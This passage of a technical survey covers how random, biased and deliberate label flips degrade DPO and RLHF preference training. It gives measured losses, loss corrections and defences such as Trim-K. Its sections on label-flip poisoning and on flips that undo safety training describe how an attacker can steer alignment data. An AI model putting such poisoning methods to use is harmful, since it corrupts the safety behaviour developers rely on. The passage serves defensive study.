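| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% |

Every round improved performance when the labels were clean. With 30% of the labels flipped, the second round added two points and the third lost them, leaving less than a quarter of the improvement achieved with clean labels. The loss from flipped labels therefore roughly doubled, from 5.2 points after the first round to 10.7 after the third.

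The first-round results closely match the simple theory. Clean labels raised the win rate to 8.2 points above 50%. Multiplying that gain by $1-2\varepsilon$ predicts gains of 6.6 points with 10% flips and 3.3 with 30%, and the actual gains were 6.8 and 3.0. This linear relationship is consistent with Gao and colleagues' curve, because a win rate near 50% is far from the range where win rates flatten. But with 1,000 test prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so some of the close fit is luck.

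Fu and Xue attribute the later losses to the reference model, which carries errors from one round into the next. They replace it with a weighted average of the models from all rounds so far. This raised the third-round result with 30% flips from 53.2% to 58.9%. It raised the result with clean labels more, from 63.9% to 70.8%, so the averaging may help for reasons mostly unrelated to flipped labels. Longer training alone could also make flips more harmful, since it gives the model more time to memorize them.

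### Other recent measurements

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) is a useful check on Gao and colleagues' results because it also covers TL;DR summaries and Anthropic's dialogue data and measures win rates against the starting model. Across two models and two datasets, DPO's win rates with clean labels were 72–85%. Flipping 20% of the labels lowered them by 5.0 to 8.5 points, and flipping another 20% lowered them by a further 8.5 to 10.9. The losses grew as more labels were flipped, as they did in Gao and colleagues' results, but more gently. With 40% of labels wrong, the model and dataset pair with the highest clean win rate kept 56% of its gain over the starting model, while the others kept between 19% and 32%. This would be expected if high win rates understate how much signal is lost.

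The most direct comparison is between a model trained on flipped labels and one trained by the same method on clean labels. A score of 50% means the flips did not hurt performance. Luo and colleagues found that DPO scored 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped and 34.5% with 30% flipped. Its mean score across flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30% was 40.7%, which implies a score of about 41.7% at 20%.

*TLRS-DPO* reports that DPO's performance on AlpacaEval 2 fell by 8.7% when 20% of the labels were randomly flipped. The paper doesn't specify whether this means percentage points or a share of the original score. DPO's win rate with clean labels was 62.8%, so the loss was 8.7 points in the first case and about 5.5 in the second. It's also unclear which model the figure describes, though the main experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral. In the GAPO experiments of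 Cho and colleagues, similar models trained with DPO won only 38% and 25% of comparisons on the same benchmark. The two papers may have used different opponents or judges, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

Some newer tests use SimPO, a relative of DPO that drops the reference model and averages an answer's log-probability over its length. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) reports that SimPO's average score on three benchmarks fell from 24.9% with 10% of labels flipped to 23.1% with 20% flipped. The drop was larger in Cho and colleagues' results for Mistral-7B, where flipping 20% of labels lowered SimPO's length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score from 32.1% to 25.1%. Three other runs with clean labels scored between 30.4% and 33.0%, so chance differences between runs don't explain the seven-point loss.

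### Plain DPO across the studies

The next table shows how many percentage points plain DPO lost at each rate of injected noise, except for the film reviews, where the figures are mean rewards.

| Study | Model and data | Measure | Clean score | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | T5, 0.8B; summaries and dialogue | win rate over starting model | – | <10 | <20 | <30 | – |
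| Chowdhury and colleagues | GPT-2 large, 0.8B; film reviews | mean reward | 0.99 | – | – | – | 0.11 |
| Xu and colleagues | Pythia-1B; UltraFeedback | accuracy | 68.2 | 6.5 | 9.6 | 12.8 | 16.4 |
| Xu and colleagues | Pythia-1B; Golden HH | accuracy | 98.9 | 5.4 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 40.3 |
| Wu and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B; HH-RLHF | accuracy | 63.6 | – | 2.3 | – | 8.4 |
| Cho and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B; HH-RLHF | accuracy | 63.3 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 6.3 |
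| Liu and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B; PKU-SafeRLHF | share of safe answers | 42.9 | 3.6 | 9.2 | 11.9 | – |
| Fu and Xue | Llama-3.2-3B; Anthropic dialogue, three rounds | win rate over starting model | 63.9 | 4.2 | – | 10.7 | – |
| Kim and colleagues | Phi-3-mini; UltraFeedback | win rate over chosen answers, AI judge | 43.8 | – | – | 7.6 | – |
| *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* | PaLM 2-XS; Plasma Plan | win rate over PaLM 2-L | 83.2 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.6 | – |
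| Liang and colleagues | Mistral-7B; UltraFeedback | win rate over an older OpenAI model | 90.6 | – | 4.4 | – | 7.9 |
| Kong and colleagues | Llama-2-7B; Golden HH | "reward accuracy" | 92.5 at 10% | – | 9.9 | 24.0 | 39.3 |
| *Unbiased Alignment* | two models; HH and TL;DR | win rate over starting model | 72.2–85.4 | – | 5.0–8.5 | – | 15.6–19.4 |
| *TLRS-DPO* | 7B or 8B model; AlpacaEval 2 | win rate | 62.8 | – | 5.5 or 8.7 | – | – |
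| Luo and colleagues | DPO on flipped labels against DPO on clean labels | win rate | 50 | 4.1 | 8.3 | 15.5 | – |

Kong and colleagues' losses start from their result with 10% flips, so they leave out the cost of the first 10%.

### Why the losses differ

The accuracy lost to flipped labels depends heavily on the dataset. Xu and colleagues trained the same 1-billion-parameter model on two datasets and tested each version on labels without injected noise. Flipping 40% of the training labels lowered accuracy by 40 points on Golden HH and by 16 on UltraFeedback. The better answers in Golden HH are easy to recognize, so a model trained without flips scores almost 99% and its accuracy can fall much further. But the flips removed a larger share of the model's advantage over guessing on UltraFeedback (90%) than on Golden HH (82%). The drop in points can therefore be large because the task is easy,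 or small because the model learned little even without flips.

Model size seems to matter less than the data. Kong and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model and Xu and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model declined at a similar rate on what appears to be the same dataset. With 40% of labels flipped, the larger model scored 53.2% and the smaller one 58.6%. The larger model was not visibly more robust, but the two studies used different training settings, so their results don't isolate the effect of size.

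A larger network can learn the general rule better but can also memorize more flipped labels. In an experiment with very small networks and heavy noise, *ADPO* (2025) reported DPO scores of 0.420 with a small network, 0.440 with a medium one and 0.416 with a large one. The paper interprets this as overfitting in the larger networks, but the differences are slight and the score doesn't fall steadily with size.

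The choice of measure can change the result even for the same trained models. When Kim and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels, DPO lost 1.6 points according to a reward model and 7.6 according to an AI judge. Xu and colleagues found that flipping 10% of the labels in Golden HH lowered accuracy by only 5 points but lowered the win rate from 87.0% to 34.1%. When they flipped 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback, accuracy was barely above guessing, but the win rate was 64.4%, close to the 67.0% with clean labels and higher than with 20% flipped. Accuracy and win rate needn't move together, but the higher win rate with more flipped labels suggests that something other than the flips was affecting it.

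Errors already in the data also distort the comparison, because Gao and colleagues' error rates count all the wrong labels, while most other rows count only the injected flips. If 22% of labels were already wrong by Gao and colleagues' definition, flipping 40% of all labels at random would raise the share of wrong labels to 44%. A study that flips 40% of ordinary human labels may therefore be testing the steep end of their curve.

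Second, errors in the test labels hide part of the loss. If a share $e$ of the test labels is wrong at random, a model with true accuracy $a$ has a measured accuracy of

$$e + (1-2e)\,a.$$

If 25% of the test labels were wrong, every measured change in accuracy would be half its true size. The 8.4 points that DPO lost on HH-RLHF in Wu and colleagues' experiment would then correspond to a true loss of about 17 points. Nobody knows the error rate of that test set, so this calculation only indicates how large the distortion could be.

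Training length is the hardest factor to assess because the studies also differ in learning rate, batch size and $\beta$. Fu and Xue's three rounds suggest that flips reduce performance more as training continues. When Liu and colleagues ran DPO on safety data for three epochs instead of the usual one, accuracy on held-out pairs stagnated or fell. Those data contained no injected flips, so the run shows that long training can be harmful but doesn't measure how much the harm grows with the flip rate.

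### Safety behaviour and larger models

The loss can be serious when the labels are meant to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Liu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on safety preferences from PKU-SafeRLHF and counted unsafe answers with two automatic classifiers, MD-Judge and Nemotron Safety Guard:

| Model | Unsafe, MD-Judge | Unsafe, Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 73.3% | 26.9% |
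| DPO, clean labels | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| DPO, 10% flips | 60.8% | 17.4% |
| DPO, 20% flips | 66.3% | 23.9% |
| DPO, 30% flips | 69.1% | 25.2% |

The two classifiers flagged very different numbers of answers as unsafe, but by both measures, flipping 30% of the labels removed about three quarters of the improvement. The win rate, which is how often GPT-4.1 mini judged the model's answer safer than the dataset's chosen answer, fell only from 44.2% after clean training to 41.8% with 30% flips, so a developer who checked only the win rate could miss most of the damage.

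*Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) also found that DPO's safety win rate fell markedly as the share of flipped labels rose from 0% to 40%. How much stronger models would lose is less clear, because Liu and colleagues flipped labels only for Pythia-2.8B, on which DPO had a modest effect even with clean labels. On Llama-3.2-3B, clean DPO training reduced unsafe answers from 66.8% to 11.3%, according to MD-Judge. Flipped labels could undo much more there, but the stronger model might also withstand them better.

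Tests with deliberately flipped labels have used models of up to about 8 billion parameters. Im and Li used Llama-3.1-8B in their test with very short answers about traits, and Xu and colleagues also tested that model. A search of preprints found no such test on a model with around 70 billion parameters or at frontier scale. The companies that train the largest models may have run their own tests, but no published measurements show how much flipped labels reduce those models' performance.

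## Errors that are biased or deliberate

Most remedies for flipped labels assume that errors are random, and most experiments add them at random, but real preferences show clear patterns. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer answers are over-represented among chosen answers, and that agreement with the user's beliefs is one of the best predictors of which answer people prefer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that models trained to predict preferences favour similar features, such as jargon, bullet points and vague statements, and suggests that some of these biases come from the human labels. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a public French government site where people compare chatbots, warns that users may favour answers that are longer, more confident or have more emojis, even when the information is much the same.

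Longer answers are often better, so none of this proves that the labels are wrong. But if labellers prefer length for its own sake, nearly all their errors will favour a longer answer over a better, shorter one.

### Why random flips cancel and biased ones add up

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, each with one clearly better answer, and 300 of them concern medical questions. A judge mislabels 200 pairs, so the overall flip rate is 20% wherever the errors fall. If they fall at random, about 60 are on medical pairs, and about 80% of the medical labels still favor the better answer. If the judge favors confident medical advice and all 200 errors fall on medical pairs, the flip rate in that group is 67%.

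The next table shows the preference for the better medical answer that each loss would produce with unlimited data of this kind. The correct value is 1, and cDPO and rDPO both assume a 20% flip rate.

| Loss | Flips spread evenly | All flips on medical pairs |
|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| DPO | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| rDPO | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Sigmoid loss, or Dr. DPO with $\beta' = 1$ | 1.00 | 0.00 |

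The methods that recover best from random flips do worst here.

Random flips can also produce a wrong majority, but only by chance. With 20% flips, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time in a group of five similar pairs, and practically never in a group of 300. But collecting more labels from the biased judge would not lower its 67% flip rate on medical pairs.

A one-sided error can reverse a preference at a rate below 50%. The judge in the earlier examples reverses only labels that favour the shorter answer. If the true preference for that answer is $P$, the preference flips once the judge reverses more than a share $1 - 1/(2P)$ of those labels. This threshold is 44% for a preference of 0.9 and 17% for a preference of 0.6.

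This assumes the model can tell medical prompts from the others. If it couldn't, it would learn a single preference from all 1,000 pairs, and the 80% of labels that are correct would outweigh the rest. A capable language model recognizes medical questions easily, so it can learn the judge's mistake as an exception to the general rule.

### Error rates that vary from pair to pair

Biased or deliberate errors can be described in general by a flip rate that depends on the prompt and the two responses, $\varepsilon(x, y_1, y_2)$. Uniform flips are the special case in which this rate is constant. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines noise this way for agents that learn from comparisons of their behaviour. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that preference data for language models usually have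 this type of noise, because complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement.

The rate of wrong labels can vary between prompts without reversing any preference, as long as the labels on each prompt are flipped at random and less than 50% of the time. Errors can reverse a preference when their rate depends on which answer is better.

In principle, one could correct each pair with its own flip rate, but a single label isn't enough to estimate that rate, so methods need another source of information. *PLC-DPO* uses the model being trained. It treats every label as having a hidden state (clean, flipped or tied) and estimates the probability of each state from the pair's margin. The correction starts after a warm-up period and applies only where the estimate is confident.

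Using the margin to detect flipped labels can work when most similar pairs have correct labels. But in the medical example, the model would probably treat the 100 correct labels as flipped. Dr. DPO also relies on the margin, and it performed worse than plain DPO when Cho and colleagues flipped labels according to length.

### Separating a bias from a preference

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, model the bias directly. The developer first names an attribute, such as length or Markdown formatting. Annotator $k$ then judges answers as if the attribute added $\theta_k$ to the reward, and the loss on a pair becomes

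$$-\log\sigma(u + b_k), \qquad b_k = \theta_k\,(\delta_w - \delta_l),$$

where $\delta$ is 1 for an answer that has the attribute and 0 for one that doesn't. The weight on the pair changes from $\sigma(-u)$ to $\sigma(-u-b_k)$. For an annotator with a bias of 1 towards long answers, a pair with a margin of zero has a weight of 0.27 if the long answer won and 0.73 if the short one did. A label that the bias already explains teaches the model less, while a choice made in spite of the bias teaches it more.

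Estimating $\theta_k$ is difficult. Adding a constant $c$ to the true reward of every long answer and subtracting $c$ from every annotator's bias leaves the predicted votes unchanged. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the votes therefore determine how the annotators' biases differ, but not their average. If everyone favours long answers equally, no amount of voting data can show whether length is a shared bias or something people really value. The developer has to decide, either by keeping the attribute as common as it was in the reference model's answers or by setting a target. This limit applies to any method that uses only the votes.

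The choice matters because DPO amplifies small biases. At its optimum, a shared bias of $c$ multiplies the odds of an answer with the attribute, compared with the same answer without it, by $e^{c/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = 1$, the factor is about 22,000. (DPO amplifies genuine preferences by the same rule.)

To test BA-DPO, Ferrara and colleagues signed each answer in UltraFeedback with a first name as a marker of gender and race. Sixty simulated annotators favoured certain names, with an average bias of about 1 for each attribute. DPO raised the probability of the favoured marker from an even chance to 0.96, and BA-DPO removed 81–95% of that shift. This was an easy test because the simulated votes exactly followed the model that BA-DPO assumes. On MultiPref, which has real annotators, BA-DPO removed about half of DPO's increase in answer length with no loss in judged quality.

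Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues had earlier tried to supply the missing information with extra data. Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025), in *One Goal, Many Challenges*, assume that a share $1-\sum_i\varepsilon_i$ of the labels follow the true preference $p^*$ and a share $\varepsilon_i$ follow bias $i$:

$$p^{\text{obs}} = \Big(1-\sum_i \varepsilon_i\Big)\,p^* + \sum_i \varepsilon_i\,p_i^{b}.$$

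Here $\varepsilon_i$ isn't a flip rate. If 30% of the labels come from a judge who always picks the longer answer, and the longer answer is better half the time, only 15% of all labels are wrong.

Their method, CNRPO, needs a small auxiliary dataset for each bias, in which that bias is especially common. It first trains the model to display each bias when a particular marker appears in the prompt. One model can thus imitate several biased ones. In the second stage it trains on the main dataset with the loss

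$$-\log\sigma\big(\gamma\,h(x) - \beta\,h_{\text{ref}}(x) + \alpha\,h_{\text{bias}}(x)\big),$$

where $h$ is the log of how much more probable a model makes the chosen answer than the rejected one. The three terms come from the model in training, the reference model and the same model with the marker present. As in BA-DPO, a label counts for less if the biased version would have made the same choice. But the auxiliary data also contain ordinary labels, so the biased version learns some true preferences, and the method then steers away from those too.

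For the length experiments, Afzali and colleagues took UltraFeedback pairs with very large differences in length and the longer answer as the chosen one. By their description, the original label already favoured the longer answer in these pairs, so many of the "noisy" labels may have been correct. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, and GPT-4 compared its answers to 150 prompts with those of the starting model:

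| Method | Win rate, 30% biased | Average length | Win rate, 50% biased | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 33.5% | 366 | 29.4% | 361 |
| DPO | 36.2% | 407 | 35.5% | 418 |
| IPO | 45.2% | 372 | 43.3% | 426 |
| CNRPO | 48.9% | 363 | 46.2% | 352 |
| rDPO | 57.0% | 450 | 58.3% | 472 |

CNRPO kept answers short and beat DPO, but it didn't beat the starting model. rDPO had the highest win rate and by far the longest answers, as one would expect if it strengthens the preference in the labels. It is hard to tell whether its answers were better, because GPT-4 may itself favour length. With 150 prompts, each win rate also has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

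The results for harmfulness are clearer. Afzali and colleagues swapped labels in Anthropic's harmlessness data to favour the more harmful answer. When 5–15% of the labels were swapped, a reward model gave CNRPO's answers harmfulness scores of 2.5–2.9, while the other methods' answers scored 3.2–4.0. CNRPO also produced the shortest and least harmful answers when both biases were present. However, Afzali and colleagues report no win rates for either test, so CNRPO's effect on helpfulness is unknown.

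Both methods require the developer to know which bias to look for. Ferrara and colleagues found that declaring one of two biases removed only part of it and left the other in the model. Removing a bias can also remove something useful. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which two ways of making reward models less sensitive to length lowered the models' overall accuracy and more than doubled their failures on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

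### Deliberate flips and the fixed gradient shift

Someone with access to the labels could also flip them on purpose, to push the model towards behaviour the developer doesn't want. This requires no new prompts or answers, so the altered data look ordinary. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, consider what a developer can do knowing that at most $K$ labels are false, but not which ones.

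Their defence applies to log-linear models, in which the features $\psi(x,y)$ of each answer are fixed and training changes only the weights on them. Let $v = \psi(x,y_w) - \psi(x,y_l)$ be the difference between the two answers' features. The gradient of the DPO loss on a correct label is $-\beta\,\sigma(-u)\,v$. Flipping the label reverses the signs of both $u$ and $v$, which gives $\beta\,\sigma(u)\,v$. Since $\sigma(u) + \sigma(-u) = 1$, the flip changes the gradient by

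$$\beta\,\sigma(u)\,v + \beta\,\sigma(-u)\,v = \beta v.$$

The shift that a flip causes in a pair's gradient does not depend on the margin, so it is the same at the first step of training and at the last. Its size, $s = \beta\lVert v\rVert$, is also the same whichever answer is labeled "chosen", so a developer can compute it from data that may already contain flips. The sum of the $K$ largest values of $s$, divided by the number of pairs, $N$, is the most that any $K$ flips can change the average gradient.

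At the start of training, random label flips on average only reduce the size of the total gradient, as in Im and Li's analysis, but deliberate flips can also change its direction.

### Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K

Trim-K ranks the pairs by $s$, discards the $K$ with the highest values and runs ordinary DPO on the rest. It removes the pairs on which a flipped label would do the most damage, without detecting which labels were flipped, so most of the removed pairs may be correctly labeled.

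Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but gives the pair at rank $r$ within the top $K$ a weight of

$$e^{-(K+1-r)/\tau}.$$

In the main experiment, $K$ is 48,000 and $\tau$ is 20,000. The highest-ranked pair has a weight of 0.09, the pair in the middle of the group 0.30, and the last pair almost 1. Together, these reductions are equivalent to discarding about 30,000 of the 48,000 pairs.

Yang and colleagues prove that, wherever the flips fall, the average gradient under Trim-K differs from the gradient on the full, clean dataset by at most

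$$B + \frac{K\,\delta}{N-K}.$$

The second term covers flips that trimming misses, and $\delta$ is the largest score among the pairs that remain. $B$ is how much the average gradient on clean labels changes when trimming discards good pairs. Soft-Trim-K has a similar guarantee. Both guarantees fail if there are more than $K$ flips.

The guarantee doesn't establish that trimming is better than doing nothing. Suppose 200 of 1,000 pairs have a score of 1, the rest have scores up to 0.5, and an attacker can flip 200 labels. Under plain DPO, the gradient error is at most $200/1000 = 0.2$. Under Trim-K, the limit is $B + 100/800 = B + 0.125$, which is lower if $B$ is below 0.075. But the only general bound Yang and colleagues give for $B$ is 0.3 in this case. Trimming helps if the discarded pairs would affect training in roughly the same way as the others, and can do harm otherwise.

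If training stays within a limited region around the reference model, the gradient bound also limits how far the finished model can drift from the clean one, however long training lasts. Their KL divergence is at most $\tfrac12(\Delta/\mu)^2$, where $\Delta$ is the gradient error and $\mu$ measures the curvature of the loss. This limit can be very loose. With the 384 features used in the main experiment and $\beta = 1$, $\mu$ can't exceed about 0.0026, so even a gradient error of 0.01 gives a limit of at least 7, while the largest divergence in the experiments was about 1.1. Yang and colleagues therefore also test versions with a penalty on moving the weights away from the reference model, which raises the curvature but adds an error of its own.

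### Defences against flips at a known limit

The main experiment used 160,000 training pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset drawn from Reddit. A small, frozen embedding model supplied the features. Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in three ways, which they call a severe stress test and not an estimate of real attacks. They measured each resulting model's KL divergence from the model that plain DPO learns from clean labels, using 100 candidate answers per prompt. A lower divergence means a closer match, but not necessarily better answers.

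| Method | Random flips | Flips on exactly the pairs Trim-K discards | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| rDPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |

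rDPO was by far the best method against random flips and the worst against the targeted attack, where it ended up more than three times as far from the clean model as plain DPO. Its correction explains much of this. Repeating the calculation above with the rDPO loss shows that each flip shifts the gradient by $\beta v/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 2.5 times as much as under DPO when $\varepsilon = 0.3$. If the flips are random, the larger shifts still average out. If someone has chosen them, they don't.

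Trim-K did very well when all the flips fell on the pairs it discards. Its remaining divergence of 0.018 is the same as on clean data with the same number of pairs removed, so all of it comes from losing good pairs. Soft-Trim-K's divergence on clean data was 0.007. In the targeted attack, only 42% of the flipped pairs were among those Trim-K discarded. Trimming lowered the flip rate from 30% to about 25% but also removed nearly 28,000 correct labels, and Trim-K did slightly worse than plain DPO.

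The penalty provides most of the protection against the targeted attack. The penalty alone reduced DPO's divergence from 0.289 to 0.130, and adding trimming lowered it only slightly more, to 0.118. WDPO, an existing method for data whose preferences shift between training and use, had an even lower divergence of 0.103. But its divergence from the clean model was almost as high, at 0.096, when no labels had been flipped, so it probably resists the attack by keeping the model close to the reference whatever the labels are.

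Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on smaller samples of 6,000 pairs from three datasets. These divergences compare only two answers per prompt, so they are lower than those above:

| Dataset | Flips | DPO | DPO with penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| | 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
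| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| | 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| | 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

With 5% of labels flipped, the penalty did more harm than the attack, and plain DPO was as good as any method in the table. With 30% flipped, the penalty helped a great deal, and trimming added almost nothing.

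A developer also has to choose $K$. With 20% of labels flipped, the versions with a penalty beat plain DPO on all three datasets at every assumed limit from 0% to 32%, so a wrong guess did little harm. For the versions without a penalty, the best setting on held-out data was nearly always $K = 0$, or no trimming. Finding that setting required comparison with a model trained on clean labels, which a developer under attack wouldn't have.

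### Beyond log-linear models

The theory doesn't cover full language models. When training changes the inner layers, the features of each answer change too, and a flip shifts the gradient by

$$\beta\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big],$$

which depends on the current weights. A pair that seems harmless at the start may become influential later, so a ranking computed before training can go out of date. The loss of such a network also lacks the simple curved shape that the proof needs to limit the model's drift.

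Yang and colleagues ran a first test on a network with 272 trainable weights, made up of eight hidden units on top of frozen features. In a targeted attack on 30% of the labels, the divergence from the clean model was 0.213 for DPO, 0.141 with the penalty, and 0.115 with the penalty and Trim-K. Recomputing the scores every 500 steps lowered the last figure to 0.106. Trim-K without the penalty was again worse than plain DPO, at 0.297 with fixed scores and 0.294 with recomputed ones. In a language model with billions of weights, computing these scores would take a separate gradient calculation for every pair, and the experiments don't show whether the ranking would be useful in such a model.

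## Whether a separate reward model makes training less vulnerable

A developer worried about wrong labels could go back to RLHF and put a reward model between the labels and the language model. Researchers disagree about whether this would help.

### The argument over smoothing

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that DPO is more vulnerable to wrong labels because it lacks the "smoothing effect" of a separately trained reward model. It says developers therefore tend to use DPO only for models that are already well aligned and for carefully cleaned data. The survey bases this on other papers and doesn't measure the effect itself.

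A separate reward model could plausibly make training less vulnerable to wrong labels. In RLHF, a wrong label changes only the reward model's weights. If the reward model memorizes a flipped pair, the language model may be unaffected, because it trains on scores for new answers that are unlikely to resemble the memorized one. In DPO, the memorization happens in the language model's own weights. A reward model also lets developers catch problems before they train the language model. They can test it on held-out pairs, average several reward models, or use several to correct labels that conflict with their scores, as Wang and colleagues did with ten.

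The opposing argument is that RLHF fits its reward model to the same labels as DPO, with the same logistic loss. With unlimited data, flipped labels would therefore shrink the reward gap exactly as they shrink DPO's margin, and RLHF's second stage would use that reward to produce the same language model as DPO.

The second stage also tends to steer the language model toward answers that the reward model overrates, because the language model keeps writing new answers and training reinforces those that score highly. Suppose the reward model scores one in a thousand of the starting model's answers a full point too high and is right about the rest, which are all equally good. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the overrated answers by about 22,000, as in the earlier example of a shared bias, and their share rises from 0.1% to about 96%. DPO's optimum would amplify the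 same error equally, but DPO training doesn't generate new answers and reinforce the ones that score highly.

DPO also allows early checks. Its margins are differences in an implicit reward, so a developer can test them on held-out pairs, although only after some training of the language model. A developer can also use a reward model to clean the data for DPO, as several of the methods described earlier do. Developers can therefore get most of the benefits of inspection without training the language model against a reward model's score.

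### PPO and DPO on the film reviews

Chowdhury and colleagues ran both methods on their film-review task with 40% of the labels flipped. For the PPO versions, they trained a reward model on the noisy pairs and then trained GPT-2 large against it. They also applied the conservative and robust losses to the reward model, with the difference in reward in place of DPO's margin. The mean true rewards at the end were:

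| Labels and loss | DPO | Reward model and PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, standard loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% flips, standard loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% flips, conservative loss | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% flips, robust loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

With the standard loss, flipped labels lowered the mean score by 0.21 for PPO and 0.11 for DPO, so the reward model gave no visible protection. The PPO scores had a standard deviation of 0.41, almost the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.78. Nearly every review must therefore have scored close to 0 or close to 1, which means that about 22% of the PPO model's reviews were negative, compared with about 12% of the DPO model's.

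This is still weak evidence that PPO is more vulnerable. It comes from one easy task and one small model, and the training wasn't equal. The reward model had as many training steps as DPO, but PPO then made a further pass over the training set. The result also depends on when training stops, since DPO's mean reward at step 400 was 0.72, lower than PPO's final score. The conservative loss helped PPO and hurt DPO, which reversed their order. If both methods passed on the same label errors, it should have affected them similarly. Something in the PPO stage probably matters as much as the labels, but the experiment can't show what.

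### The same regression for RLHF and DPO

Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, made the "same loss" argument precise for simple models. For RLHF they assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer. For DPO they assume a log-linear model, as Yang and colleagues did. Let $x$ be the difference between the features of the two answers. Both methods then have to estimate a vector of weights $\theta$ in the same logistic regression,

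$$P(\text{first answer preferred}) = \sigma(\theta \cdot x).$$

In RLHF, $\theta$ contains the reward weights. In DPO, it is $\beta$ times the difference between the ideal model's weights and the reference model's.

The analysis covers two sources of wrong labels. An adversary can inspect the dataset and set the labels of up to a share $\alpha$ of the pairs. Separately, labellers may want to keep their opinions private, so a randomizer flips each label with a known probability $\varepsilon$ before anyone sees it. This technique, randomized response, makes any single label deniable. To compensate for the private flips, Zhou and colleagues write a recorded label as $z = 1$ if it favours the first answer and $z = 0$ otherwise, and replace it in the loss with

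$$\tilde z = \frac{z-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The average of $\tilde z$ over the random flips is the original label. For DPO this gives the rDPO loss, apart from scaling.

Leaving out minor terms, the error in the estimated weights is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\left(A + \frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs, $d$ is the number of features and $\gamma$ is again the smallest slope of the logistic function. $A$ is the cost of the adversary's changes. More data shrinks the second term but not $A$, so random flips at a known rate only raise the amount of data needed, while deliberate changes leave a lasting error. Neither term depends on whether the developer uses RLHF or DPO.

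The methods differ in how much reward they lose for a given error in the weights. Zhou and colleagues multiply the error by $\sqrt{d\,\kappa_{\text{one}}}$ for RLHF and by $B\sqrt{\kappa_{\text{all}}}$ for DPO, where $B$ limits the length of the weight vector and is typically about $\sqrt d$. The number $\kappa_{\text{one}}$ is small if the training pairs cover the kinds of answer that one good model would write. But $\kappa_{\text{all}}$ is small only if the pairs cover the answers of every model that training could produce, which is a much stronger requirement. For example, if all the training answers have fewer than 100 words, the data contain no evidence about answers of 500 words, and DPO's loss does not account for that uncertainty.

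RLHF's apparent advantage here comes from a form of caution that theorists call pessimism, not from fitting a reward model as such. The RLHF procedure in the theorem collects every set of reward weights that is consistent with the data and chooses the language model whose worst-case reward across them is highest. This keeps the model away from answers that the data don't cover. Ordinary PPO trains against a single estimate of the reward and has no such step. The results are also upper bounds, so a larger bound for DPO doesn't prove that DPO loses more reward in any given case.

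### Privacy noise before and after corruption

$A$ depends on whether the adversary changes labels before or after the private flips. It is $\sqrt\alpha$ if the adversary acts first and $\sqrt\alpha/(1-2\varepsilon)$ if the randomizer flips labels first.

The correction formula explains the difference. Suppose the adversary changes a label from 0 to 1 before the randomizer sees it. The randomizer may flip the false label, and the correction undoes this on average, so the average of $\tilde z$ rises by exactly 1. If the adversary changes the label afterwards, no random flip follows, but the correction still scales the label up. $\tilde z$ then rises by

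$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon} - \frac{-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon} = \frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

When 40% of labels are randomly flipped for privacy, correcting for those flips multiplies any later change in the average label by 5. An adversary who changes 5% of the labels can therefore shift the corrected average by 0.05 when acting before the privacy flips and by 0.25 when acting after them. Both RLHF and DPO have this weakness if they use the correction, so a separate reward model wouldn't remove it. The same weakness affects any developer who corrects for a large flip rate and can't rule out tampering.

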